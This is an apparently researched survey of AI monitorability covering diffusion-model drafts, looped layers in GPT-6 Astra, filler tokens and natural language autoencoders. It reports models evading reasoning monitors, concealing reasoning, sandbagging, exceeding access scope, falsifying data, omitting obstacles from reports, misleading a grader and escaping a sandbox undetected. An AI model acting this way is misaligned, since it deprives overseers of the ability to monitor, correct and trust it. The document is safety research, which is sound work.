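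In an ordinary transcript, each token can depend only on those before it. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded 600 DiffusionGemma outputs on six kinds of task and found that the model settles its tokens in an order that only partly follows the text. Their measure of order is 1 if the model settles tokens strictly from left to right and 0 if position makes no difference. It was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended instructions, and about 0 for structured data. In most kinds of task the model settled 13 to 26 tokens at once, and the record does not show which of those influenced the others. In 380 of the 600 outputs, the model also reopened at least one token it had already settled.

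Some of what happens between steps is easy to interpret. When Engels and colleagues asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it was almost certain after the first step that every position beyond the 55th would be empty, although it had not yet chosen most of the words. The finished answer had 50 tokens. The expected length is the sum of (1 − *pᵢ*) over the canvas, where *pᵢ* is the probability that position *i* lies beyond the end of the answer. This sum closely tracked the final length when the researchers asked for different numbers of sentences. In code, the model often wrote the function's name and main loop first, then filled in the variables and comments that come earlier in the text.

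The drafts can also show mistakes that don't appear in the final text. In an example from the technical report, the models were asked to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and state the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, got −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's finished text gives −25 at once, followed by the same calculation, but its drafts began with −1 and moved to −15 before reaching −25. A reader who saw only the finished text might suspect that the model had guessed the answer and then written a justification, but the drafts show the answer changing as the calculation developed.

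The drafts could also show when the reasoning really is a justification produced after the fact. If an answer settles in the first step and the reasoning around it fills in much later, the answer probably did not depend on that reasoning. An ordinary transcript does not provide this evidence. The model's certainty as it settles its tokens is another possible signal, but an unreliable one. When Asaria and colleagues used it to predict whether answers were correct, it reached an AUROC of 0.75 on school mathematics but only 0.47, no better than chance, on factual questions.

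Other drafts are harder to follow because they contain more than one version of the text. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, again requesting the answer first. At the third step, the canvas mixed two sentences. One began with a two-digit answer, and the other began with a one-digit answer, with every later word one place further left. The model dropped the two-digit version at the next step, chose 9, and corrected it to 8 after working out the square roots.

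Those two sentences differed mainly in their spacing. If a model kept two different plans on the canvas in the same way, a reader could see the tokens of both but might not be able to tell which belonged to which plan. Engels and colleagues think this could happen but found no convincing case of it.

### The digit that disappears

In these examples, the finished text still contains most of what a reader needs to understand the answer, but Engels and colleagues found one case where it lacks a necessary step. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" instead of any 3 in the units place. For the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, the correct output would be 1, 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. Calculating 3 + 5 = 8 requires the 3, but the 3 must not appear in the answer.

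When DiffusionGemma got this right, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following terms, and replaced it with "Gold" after those terms had settled. At other times "Gold" never rose above second or third place in the list and the 3 stayed in the text, perhaps because early, confident choices are hard for the model to undo. The task is hard enough that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a standard model from Google, cannot do it without written reasoning.

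This omission is harmless because the prompt states the rule, so any reader can restore the 3. But the same process could remove a step that a reader can't infer. A monitor that received only the finished text would then miss evidence that had appeared in plain tokens on the canvas a few denoising steps earlier. Engels and colleagues accept that monitoring could in principle require access to the drafts.

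The example also affects which depth figure an overseer should use. The figure of 1.1 counts every handover as a readable point, which helps only if someone saves and reads the handovers. For a monitor that reads only finished text, the computation between readable points spans all the steps of a block. The depth of computation it can't check is then closer to the higher figure, even if every vector would be clear to anyone who looked.

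### Whether the design counts as high-depth

Redwood Research counts blends of tokens as unreadable, so it classifies DiffusionGemma as a high-depth design. In ordinary text, a token means that a particular word comes next. A blend stands for a combination of plausible words, so it has a different meaning even if its vector happens to match a real token's.

The two groups also want the classification for different purposes. Redwood wants a figure that a developer can calculate before training, so no experiment on the finished model can change it. Engels and colleagues want to know how much of a particular model's computation people can follow, which they can learn only by examining that model. Their evidence makes the lower figure reasonable for DiffusionGemma as released, provided that the overseer keeps the drafts. It is much weaker evidence about a larger model that a company might build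 with the same design.

Redwood doubts that reading a model's internals can fully replace written reasoning, especially in larger models. It argues that models with more room for unwritten reasoning will probably learn to think in less human ways, such as pursuing several lines of thought at once or using concepts people have no words for. Engels and colleagues studied one model with 25 billion parameters, so their results cannot settle this. Repeating the restriction test on larger diffusion models could help. If Redwood is right, those models should need longer lists to keep their performance, and fewer of the listed words should match the final text.

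Engels and colleagues are cautious about extending their result because it depends heavily on how DiffusionGemma works and how Google DeepMind trained it. Its formula pulls the vectors towards those of real tokens, and a different way of passing vectors on might not. Extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes could also make the vectors much less readable. DiffusionGemma had some reinforcement learning, but it started from a finished text model, and the whole conversion used less than a tenth as many training tokens as that model had. Engels and colleagues add that people are more likely to mistake deceptive or opaque reasoning for something harmless when they call a translated vector "interpretable" than when they read ordinary written reasoning.

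The technical report says that the vectors map reliably to readable tokens, "preserving the model's algorithmic transparency", and cites Engels and colleagues and Asaria and colleagues as support. Neither study shows that. Engels and colleagues found good evidence that the snapshots are readable, but they describe the path between them as harder to follow than in an ordinary model. Asaria and colleagues measured the order in which tokens settle, not what the vectors contain.

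In its proposal for reporting on new designs, Redwood Research asks companies to state what evidence would convince them that a high-depth design does not reduce monitorability. The tests on DiffusionGemma are an early example of evidence a company could offer. For future work, Engels and colleagues suggest a more demanding test, in which researchers would train a copy of DiffusionGemma to reason strategically in its drafts and leave that reasoning out of its final answer. They could then compare how often monitors catch the reasoning when they have the lists and when they don't.

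## GPT-6 Astra: more computation between written words

Outside researchers can record DiffusionGemma's drafts step by step, but they cannot do the same with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 without publishing its design. Two days earlier, *The Information* had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token. Astra still writes a chain of thought, but it may need to put less of its reasoning there.

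### Running the same layers more than once

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs its vectors through some of its layers several times before it writes a token. The extra passes reuse the same parameters, so they add depth without making the model larger.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a language model of this kind in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has eight layers. The first two take in the text, the last two produce the output, and the four in between form a block that can run repeatedly. When the block runs 32 times, each token goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers in sequence.

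Sebastian Raschka describes several newer examples in an article prompted by Astra. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer passes in all. Its developers found that a third round improved the model too little to justify the extra computation. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 passes. In some other designs, a small trained component sets how many rounds each token gets.

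Looping mainly saves memory. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, but the model stores only half as many layer parameters. For the same training budget, some looped designs also perform better than standard ones once the model is large enough.

In a looped model, results from higher layers can return to lower ones without a written token, but only once for each extra round. Each round keeps its own entries in the key-value cache, so when Nanbeige starts processing a new token, its first round can use only the first-round results from earlier tokens. Nanbeige has the same opaque serial depth as an ordinary model with 44 layers. Looping a 60-layer model twice would put 120 layers between written tokens, while 1,000 continuous thoughts in the same model would put 60,000.

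The comparison would change if a token's first round could read what earlier tokens had stored in their last round. The model could then carry results from the last round back to the first without writing them down, and the sequence of unreadable steps would grow with the length of the text. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing cache entries between rounds to halve the cache, but the model did worse, so they kept each round's entries separate.

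### The alarm and OpenAI's reply

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says that *The Information* relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that investigators had pieced together the attack on Hugging Face largely by reading the agents' chains of thought.

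Several of the experts Kahn consulted were worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, told the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that other developers might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra has looped layers. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses looping but considers this unconfirmed, since OpenAI could also have doubled the depth by adding ordinary layers.

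If Pachocki's figure is right, it rules out the most alarming reading of the report. Redwood's formula gives a depth of 5,340 for its 60-layer example. If GPT-4 had the same depth, Astra's would be at most 10,680, which is within the range of today's open models and far below the depth of a model that reasons at length in continuous thoughts.

The figure is less informative about how Astra compares with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One could have half of GPT-4's depth and the other twice GPT-4's depth, a fourfold difference, and both would still fit the statement. Outsiders also cannot check the claim, because OpenAI has not published the depth of any of these models. Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture later.

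### What monitors caught

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, compares three monitors on tests from *Monitoring monitorability* and a few newer tests. All three monitors saw the prompt. The score, also from *Monitoring monitorability*, falls when a monitor misses cases or raises false alarms.

| What the monitor read | Score for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
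|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions only (tool calls, their results and the final output) | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than monitors that read only actions. But Astra's reasoning was less useful to monitors than Sol's, mostly because there was less of it. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, more often wrote almost nothing, and tended to omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needed. In several tests, the difference between the two models mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

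The gap did not close in two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other involving medical questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion changed Astra's answers overall, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of the opinion, much as the small model in the thyroid experiment left out the patient's sex. Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed this evidence.

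Not all of the improvement in the actions-only score is good news. In a data-theft test, Astra scored higher because it concealed the theft less skilfully than Sol, not because it tried less hard. In two other tests, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

OpenAI also measured how well Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Each test question came with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In a separate test by AISI, Astra complied in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%, and control weakened as the reasoning got longer. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a trivia question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still got the answer right, so the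 text of such a chain of thought is no evidence of how the model reached its answer.

OpenAI ran adversarial tests in which it told Astra about a monitor or instructed it to avoid detection. In these tests, Astra often evaded monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also read its actions caught nearly all sabotage but could not reliably catch deliberate underperformance.

Harder problems gave a more reassuring result. OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it worked on a programming task. The problems normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, so it could not solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour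 that needs no written reasoning.

The monitor in that test knew that it was looking for irrelevant mathematics, which is unusually easy to recognise. OpenAI's conclusion also assumes that a model that needs to write will write the incriminating part. An AI purchasing agent that favours a supplier for a bad reason may need several pages to compare prices and delivery dates, all of them innocent, without needing to write down the preference that determines its choice.

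### Better behaviour, partly judged from the same text

Astra behaved better than Sol in most of the system card's alignment tests. The first three rows of the table give results at maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits infrastructure during a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
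| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI created the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned them. Astra also misreported its coding work about a quarter as often as Sol. When a search tool was unavailable, Astra failed to say so about a tenth as often as Sol did.

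The last row of the table should be read with more caution, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding tasks by judging the chain of thought. A model that writes less incriminating reasoning will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. Astra received 47% as many serious flags as Sol, but if the monitor were 47% as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra, the two models would be misbehaving equally often. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely, because OpenAI's examples of flagged cases include extracting a service's secret key and changing a deployment safeguard, which also show up in tool calls. The tests of what the models did, such as the hacking exercise, don't have this problem.

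A second difficulty is that Astra appears to know more often than Sol that it is in a test. Its reasoning mentioned this in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. With these cases removed, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags, but this excludes only the cases where a model *wrote* that it suspected a test. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 41–51% of Apollo's samples, depending on its reasoning effort. Because of this, and because it had only three days, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

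AISI's tests for the same system card show that Astra's reasoning can still contain the evidence a monitor needs. In simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. In a subset of runs likely to lead to such attacks, Astra always considered in its reasoning which targets were in scope, but it often went on to exceed that scope. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged safety research without being asked to.

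### How much models solve without writing

A monitor has less to read when a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI tested this on mathematics problems, with no written working allowed. According to the system card, Astra is right half the time on problems that would take a strong student 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. AISI's later estimate for Astra, reported in December, was 40 minutes.

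Models without known looping can also use extra computation that leaves no readable trace. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested this in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* with *filler tokens*, a sequence that is the same for every question and so contains no information about the problem. They put the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer, and compared the result with an immediate answer. Both versions began with ten solved examples. The table gives accuracy for five of their 13 models.

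| Model | Arithmetic, immediate | Arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication, immediate | Multiplication, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Filler tokens and looped layers add different kinds of computation. Each filler token gives the model another set of vectors to compute in parallel. But because the tokens are fixed in advance, they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so the longest sequence of steps is still a single pass through the layers. Looping makes that sequence longer for every token.

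The gains may not come from the models working on the problem while they process the filler. In one test with Qwen3-235B, some benefit remained when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from drawing on the question, so the filler may have helped by changing how the model distributes its attention. Different filler sequences helped different models, and some made the results worse. But on another task, probes predicted the correct answer better from the filler's activations than from the activations of a model without filler, which suggests that an activation monitor could detect work that a text monitor misses.

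In another experiment, the prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" whenever the product was odd. The model wrote "N/A" for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, while its accuracy on the other problems stayed the same. Nothing in its output showed whether it had checked for oddness. With two more complicated rules, the filler made no significant difference. Baherwani and colleagues stress that these tasks are artificial and that the gains are small compared with those from an ordinary chain of thought.

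They also tried to strengthen the ability by training, mostly without success. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-235B strongly favor some filler sequences over others, but it gained no lasting advantage from using them. When they rewarded the model for answering a second question while its visible reasoning dealt with the first, it found ways to collect the reward without hiding any useful work on the second question in that reasoning. This fits OpenAI's finding that Astra cannot hide long reasoning in unrelated text. With a different reward, however, Qwen did learn to use ordinary words as private cues.

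### Capability, looped layers or training

OpenAI's preferred explanation for the decline is that Astra is more capable. Pachocki said that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026), days after the release, that OpenAI can rely on monitoring less and less. OpenAI's November study supports this explanation for unwritten reasoning, because models that predict ordinary text better after their initial training also solve more problems without writing. Developers constantly try to improve that prediction, so monitoring would become harder even if nobody used looped layers.

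In the filler study, GPT-5.2 solved 23.2% of the arithmetic problems and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% when they answered immediately and without filler, which suggests that a large improvement came before Astra. Baherwani and colleagues could not control the format of these two models' answers as closely as they could for most other models, and they warn against using their figures to rank models. AISI's figures for unwritten mathematics, by contrast, rise most sharply with Astra.

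The contribution of looped layers is harder to judge. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it didn't say the same about Astra's ability to reason without one, which increased along with that control. Since the November study also linked unwritten reasoning to architecture, looping could have made Astra harder to monitor by reducing how much it needs to write, even if it had no direct effect on control.

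The size of the jump doesn't show whether looping explains it, either. Astra's time for unwritten mathematics is nearly nine times Sol's, a larger increase than Pachocki's statement allows for depth. But nobody has shown how this ability grows with depth, and a few extra steps might be enough to finish a whole class of problems. OpenAI could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without looping, then comparing them at equal overall capability.

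Training is the most likely source of Astra's control over its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that such control was low in current models and fell quickly with more training after the initial phase. Astra's control instead grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but says it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. According to its November study, both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control.

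These explanations overlap. A more capable model needs fewer written steps, and training may favour the shorter reasoning. Since short reasoning accounts for most of the loss in Astra's scores, a developer might recover some of that loss through training, whatever the original cause. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a final training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output, without using a monitor as the judge. This stage improved monitorability in three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It is still unknown whether it would work on a model like Astra, which can often do without the reasoning.

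### From May to GPT-6.2 Astra

In May 2026, before Astra came out, AISI's report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) argued that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. It described how people might lose the ability to audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the report drew on 25 interviews with experts.

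By December, AISI had taken measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, as 凤凰网 reports. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. Other developers' models show the trend too, so a design choice in Astra is less likely to explain all of it, but those developers also keep their designs secret.

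OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions. Without those instructions, someone who read only the final message could easily believe that the agent had finished the task.

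The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knows when it is being tested, and greater success in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The fall in monitorability had therefore not reversed by the end of November, although the model's measured behaviour had stayed about the same or improved.

### What a clean transcript supports

The value of a clean transcript depends first on which text it contains. OpenAI's own monitors read Astra's full chain of thought, while outside users receive at most a summary of it. During AISI's tests for the system card, up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks, so a customer who sees no suspicious reasoning may have seen hardly any reasoning. AISI could generally understand the full reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was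 unclear.

Finding nothing suspicious in the full text is fairly good evidence against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning of a recognisable kind, like the secret mathematics problems. It is much weaker evidence about a decision the model can make within a few forward passes. A long chain of thought is more reassuring than a short one only if its length comes from work that would have exposed the problem.

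How much a monitor gains from reading actions as well as reasoning depends on how often both reveal the same cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all cases of misbehaviour leave evidence in the reasoning and 60% leave evidence in the actions. A monitor that reads both would have evidence of 60% of cases if the actions reveal every case that the reasoning does, and 100% if they reveal every case that the reasoning doesn't. For Astra, the score for monitors that read both fell although the score for actions alone rose, which suggests that evidence missing from its reasoning was often missing from its actions too.

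Reading actions is most valuable when the action itself is harmful, because a monitor can read the command even if the model writes little or nothing beforehand. OpenAI found that a monitor could flag many highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning. The monitor needs an accurate record of the tool calls and their results, since a model's own description of its work can leave things out.

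AISI's December tests show that even a monitor of actions can be less effective against newer models. AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the least secure version of the sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. Mythos refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version of the model without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

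Some misbehaviour involves no suspicious action. If a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its actions look like honest mistakes and could be distinguished from them only by the model's reasons. A medical answer that follows the patient's opinion rather than the evidence can also look like an honest mistake. A tester can sometimes expose these cases with evidence from outside the transcript, for example by asking again without the patient's opinion, or by checking whether a model that fails one test passes others that need the same skill.

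Developers can also monitor a model's activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI was using on its internal traffic by October 2026. Probes on the activations come first, followed by a model that reviews the text, an agent that investigates suspicious cases, a further automated investigation and finally human reviewers. The probes can respond to evidence that Astra never writes down, but the reviewers cannot tell from a probe's alarm what the model was thinking.

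## Translating vectors back into text

Several research groups have built tools that turn latent vectors into sentences. A reviewer could learn more from these sentences than from a probe's alarm. If the sentences were accurate and complete, a text monitor could read them alongside the transcript and regain the coverage it loses when a system reasons in vectors.

### A round trip through English

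In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses data into a compact form and then rebuilds the original from it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compact form is a few short paragraphs of English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

The system consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector. If *h* is the original activation and *z* the description, training tries to minimise the average of

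‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's vector. The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. Gradients can't pass through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to *h*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the activations' average squared distance from their mean. A reconstructor that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

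This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on a simpler task. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features that a model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

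### What the descriptions revealed in audits

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions referred to the language of the eventual reply long before the model began writing it, and almost never to other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

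In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces influence through the network supported this. In a third case, the user told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, a kind of automated script. The model used one anyway and added a line reading "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's output never mentioned this.

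Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's written output never showed any awareness. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers changed the model's activations to make it more or less suspicious.

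The result was reversed in a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, with the written reasoning showing awareness more often than the descriptions did. The descriptions covered only fifty points in a response thousands of tokens long, but even those taken right beside the written suspicion did not include it. A monitor that read the descriptions instead of the transcript would have caught fewer of these cases.

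In the most demanding test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI auditor to carry out a complete investigation and find the root cause of a model's behavior, with different sets of tools. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on documents about a fictional study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models used to train AI systems. Those researchers had then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

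| What the auditor could search | Effect of adding the autoencoder |
|---|---|
| No training data | Some investigations found the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved |
| All training data | The success rate rose |
| Only the initial training data, including the fictional study | No benefit, because searching worked well by itself |

The autoencoder's training data didn't include the fictional study. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to show one of the 47 habits, adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits the auditor found.

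This success depended on the choice of layer. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained autoencoders two-thirds of the way through the network, the depth they used for their other autoencoders, the resulting text mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know which layer to use could have missed the root cause.

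The verbaliser also started as a copy of the dishonest model, so it already contained some information about the fictional study before it received any activation. Its description might draw on that information and not on the activation. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what influenced a particular answer, though hardly at all to someone who wants to know what a model has learned.

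### Invented details

The descriptions regularly contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that most false claims were related to the passage's subject, and that claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

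The reconstructor is little help in sorting true claims from false ones. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by reversing one claim at a time, and found cases where the reconstruction depended on the wording of false claims.

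A reviewer can use the transcript to check a description's claims about the input, but not its claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the ones an overseer needs the tool for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means, as they did with the Russian replies.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried rewarding accurate claims directly. Doing so throughout training reduced errors in the descriptions but made them vague. For example, a description that had named a "Korean language club" became "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the reward only at the end of training improved accuracy with much less loss of detail.

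### Readable, rebuildable and predictive

A translation can read well, allow someone to rebuild the vector, or help a reader predict what the model will do. A translation that does one of these may not do the others. Suppose a model would normally answer B to a chemistry question, but answers D because the prompt includes a professor's suggestion of D. The table gives four imaginary descriptions of the model's activation just before it answers.

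| Description | Reads well? | Rebuilds the vector? | Predicts that the answer changes without the hint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A multiple-choice chemistry question. The next token is a letter." | Yes | Perhaps largely | No |
| "The model has worked out from the formula that the answer is D." | Yes | Perhaps partly | No, it suggests the opposite |
| A string of odd words whose meaning only the reconstructor has learned | No | Perhaps very well | No |
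| "The model is following the professor's suggestion." | Yes | Poorly, since it omits the subject | Yes |

The second description is the most dangerous because it sounds like an explanation, and a language model can easily write a fluent sentence whatever the activation contains.

A description can also get a high reconstruction score while leaving out something important. If the influence of the hint accounted for 1% of the variance in the activations, omitting it from the description would lower the score by at most about 0.01. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares the reconstructed vector with the original and doesn't check the claims in the description.

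In several experiments, an autoencoder's reconstruction score did not reflect the quality of its descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that Zhang and Turner deliberately started one autoencoder on implausible descriptions. Its final reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the early part of training, descriptions became less useful for revealing how a model solved mathematics problems, even as the reconstruction score kept improving.

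They also built a version that receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions contained runs of about 11 tokens copied word for word from the input, compared with about three for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, scored 0.64, while the full system scored about 0.8. Text copied from the prompt is readable and can rebuild much of the vector, but it gives no new information to a monitor that already has the transcript.

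### Testing what a translation leaves out

To check whether a translation covers a particular fact, a tester needs to know independently that the fact is in the vector. Denamganaï did this by having two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, answer multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, which showed whether the hint had changed the answer. In comparison prompts, the same hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway.

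A probe could distinguish the two situations from the activation just before the answer, so the evidence was in the vectors. Its AUROC on the two question sets was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question and the fact that an answer was coming. Monitors that read these descriptions did little better than monitors that read the description of an unrelated activation.

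Denamganaï used only one position in the text, so descriptions of earlier tokens might have mentioned the hint. At that position, however, the result directly measures missing coverage, which a high reconstruction score would not have revealed.

A second experiment used facts that anyone could check in the transcript. A monitor had to pick the true account of a conversation from a list that also held up to eight accounts with one or two details changed. Denamganaï scored the results on a scale where 0% is how well the monitor did with a description of some other conversation and 100% is a perfect score. A language model scored 92–100% with the transcript itself, but with the autoencoder's description it scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Monitors did much better at telling which of several conversations a description came from, scoring 58–74% for Qwen. The descriptions kept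 the gist of a conversation but lost the details needed to tell a true account from a similar false one.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests prediction directly. Each claim is that a particular edit to the prompt will change how often the model behaves in a certain way, and an experiment checks each one. In one case, renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated a function's range. The false claims are about edits that an investigator thought promising but that made little difference. Bazzani and Mossing report that several tools that read activations, including autoencoders, gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone.

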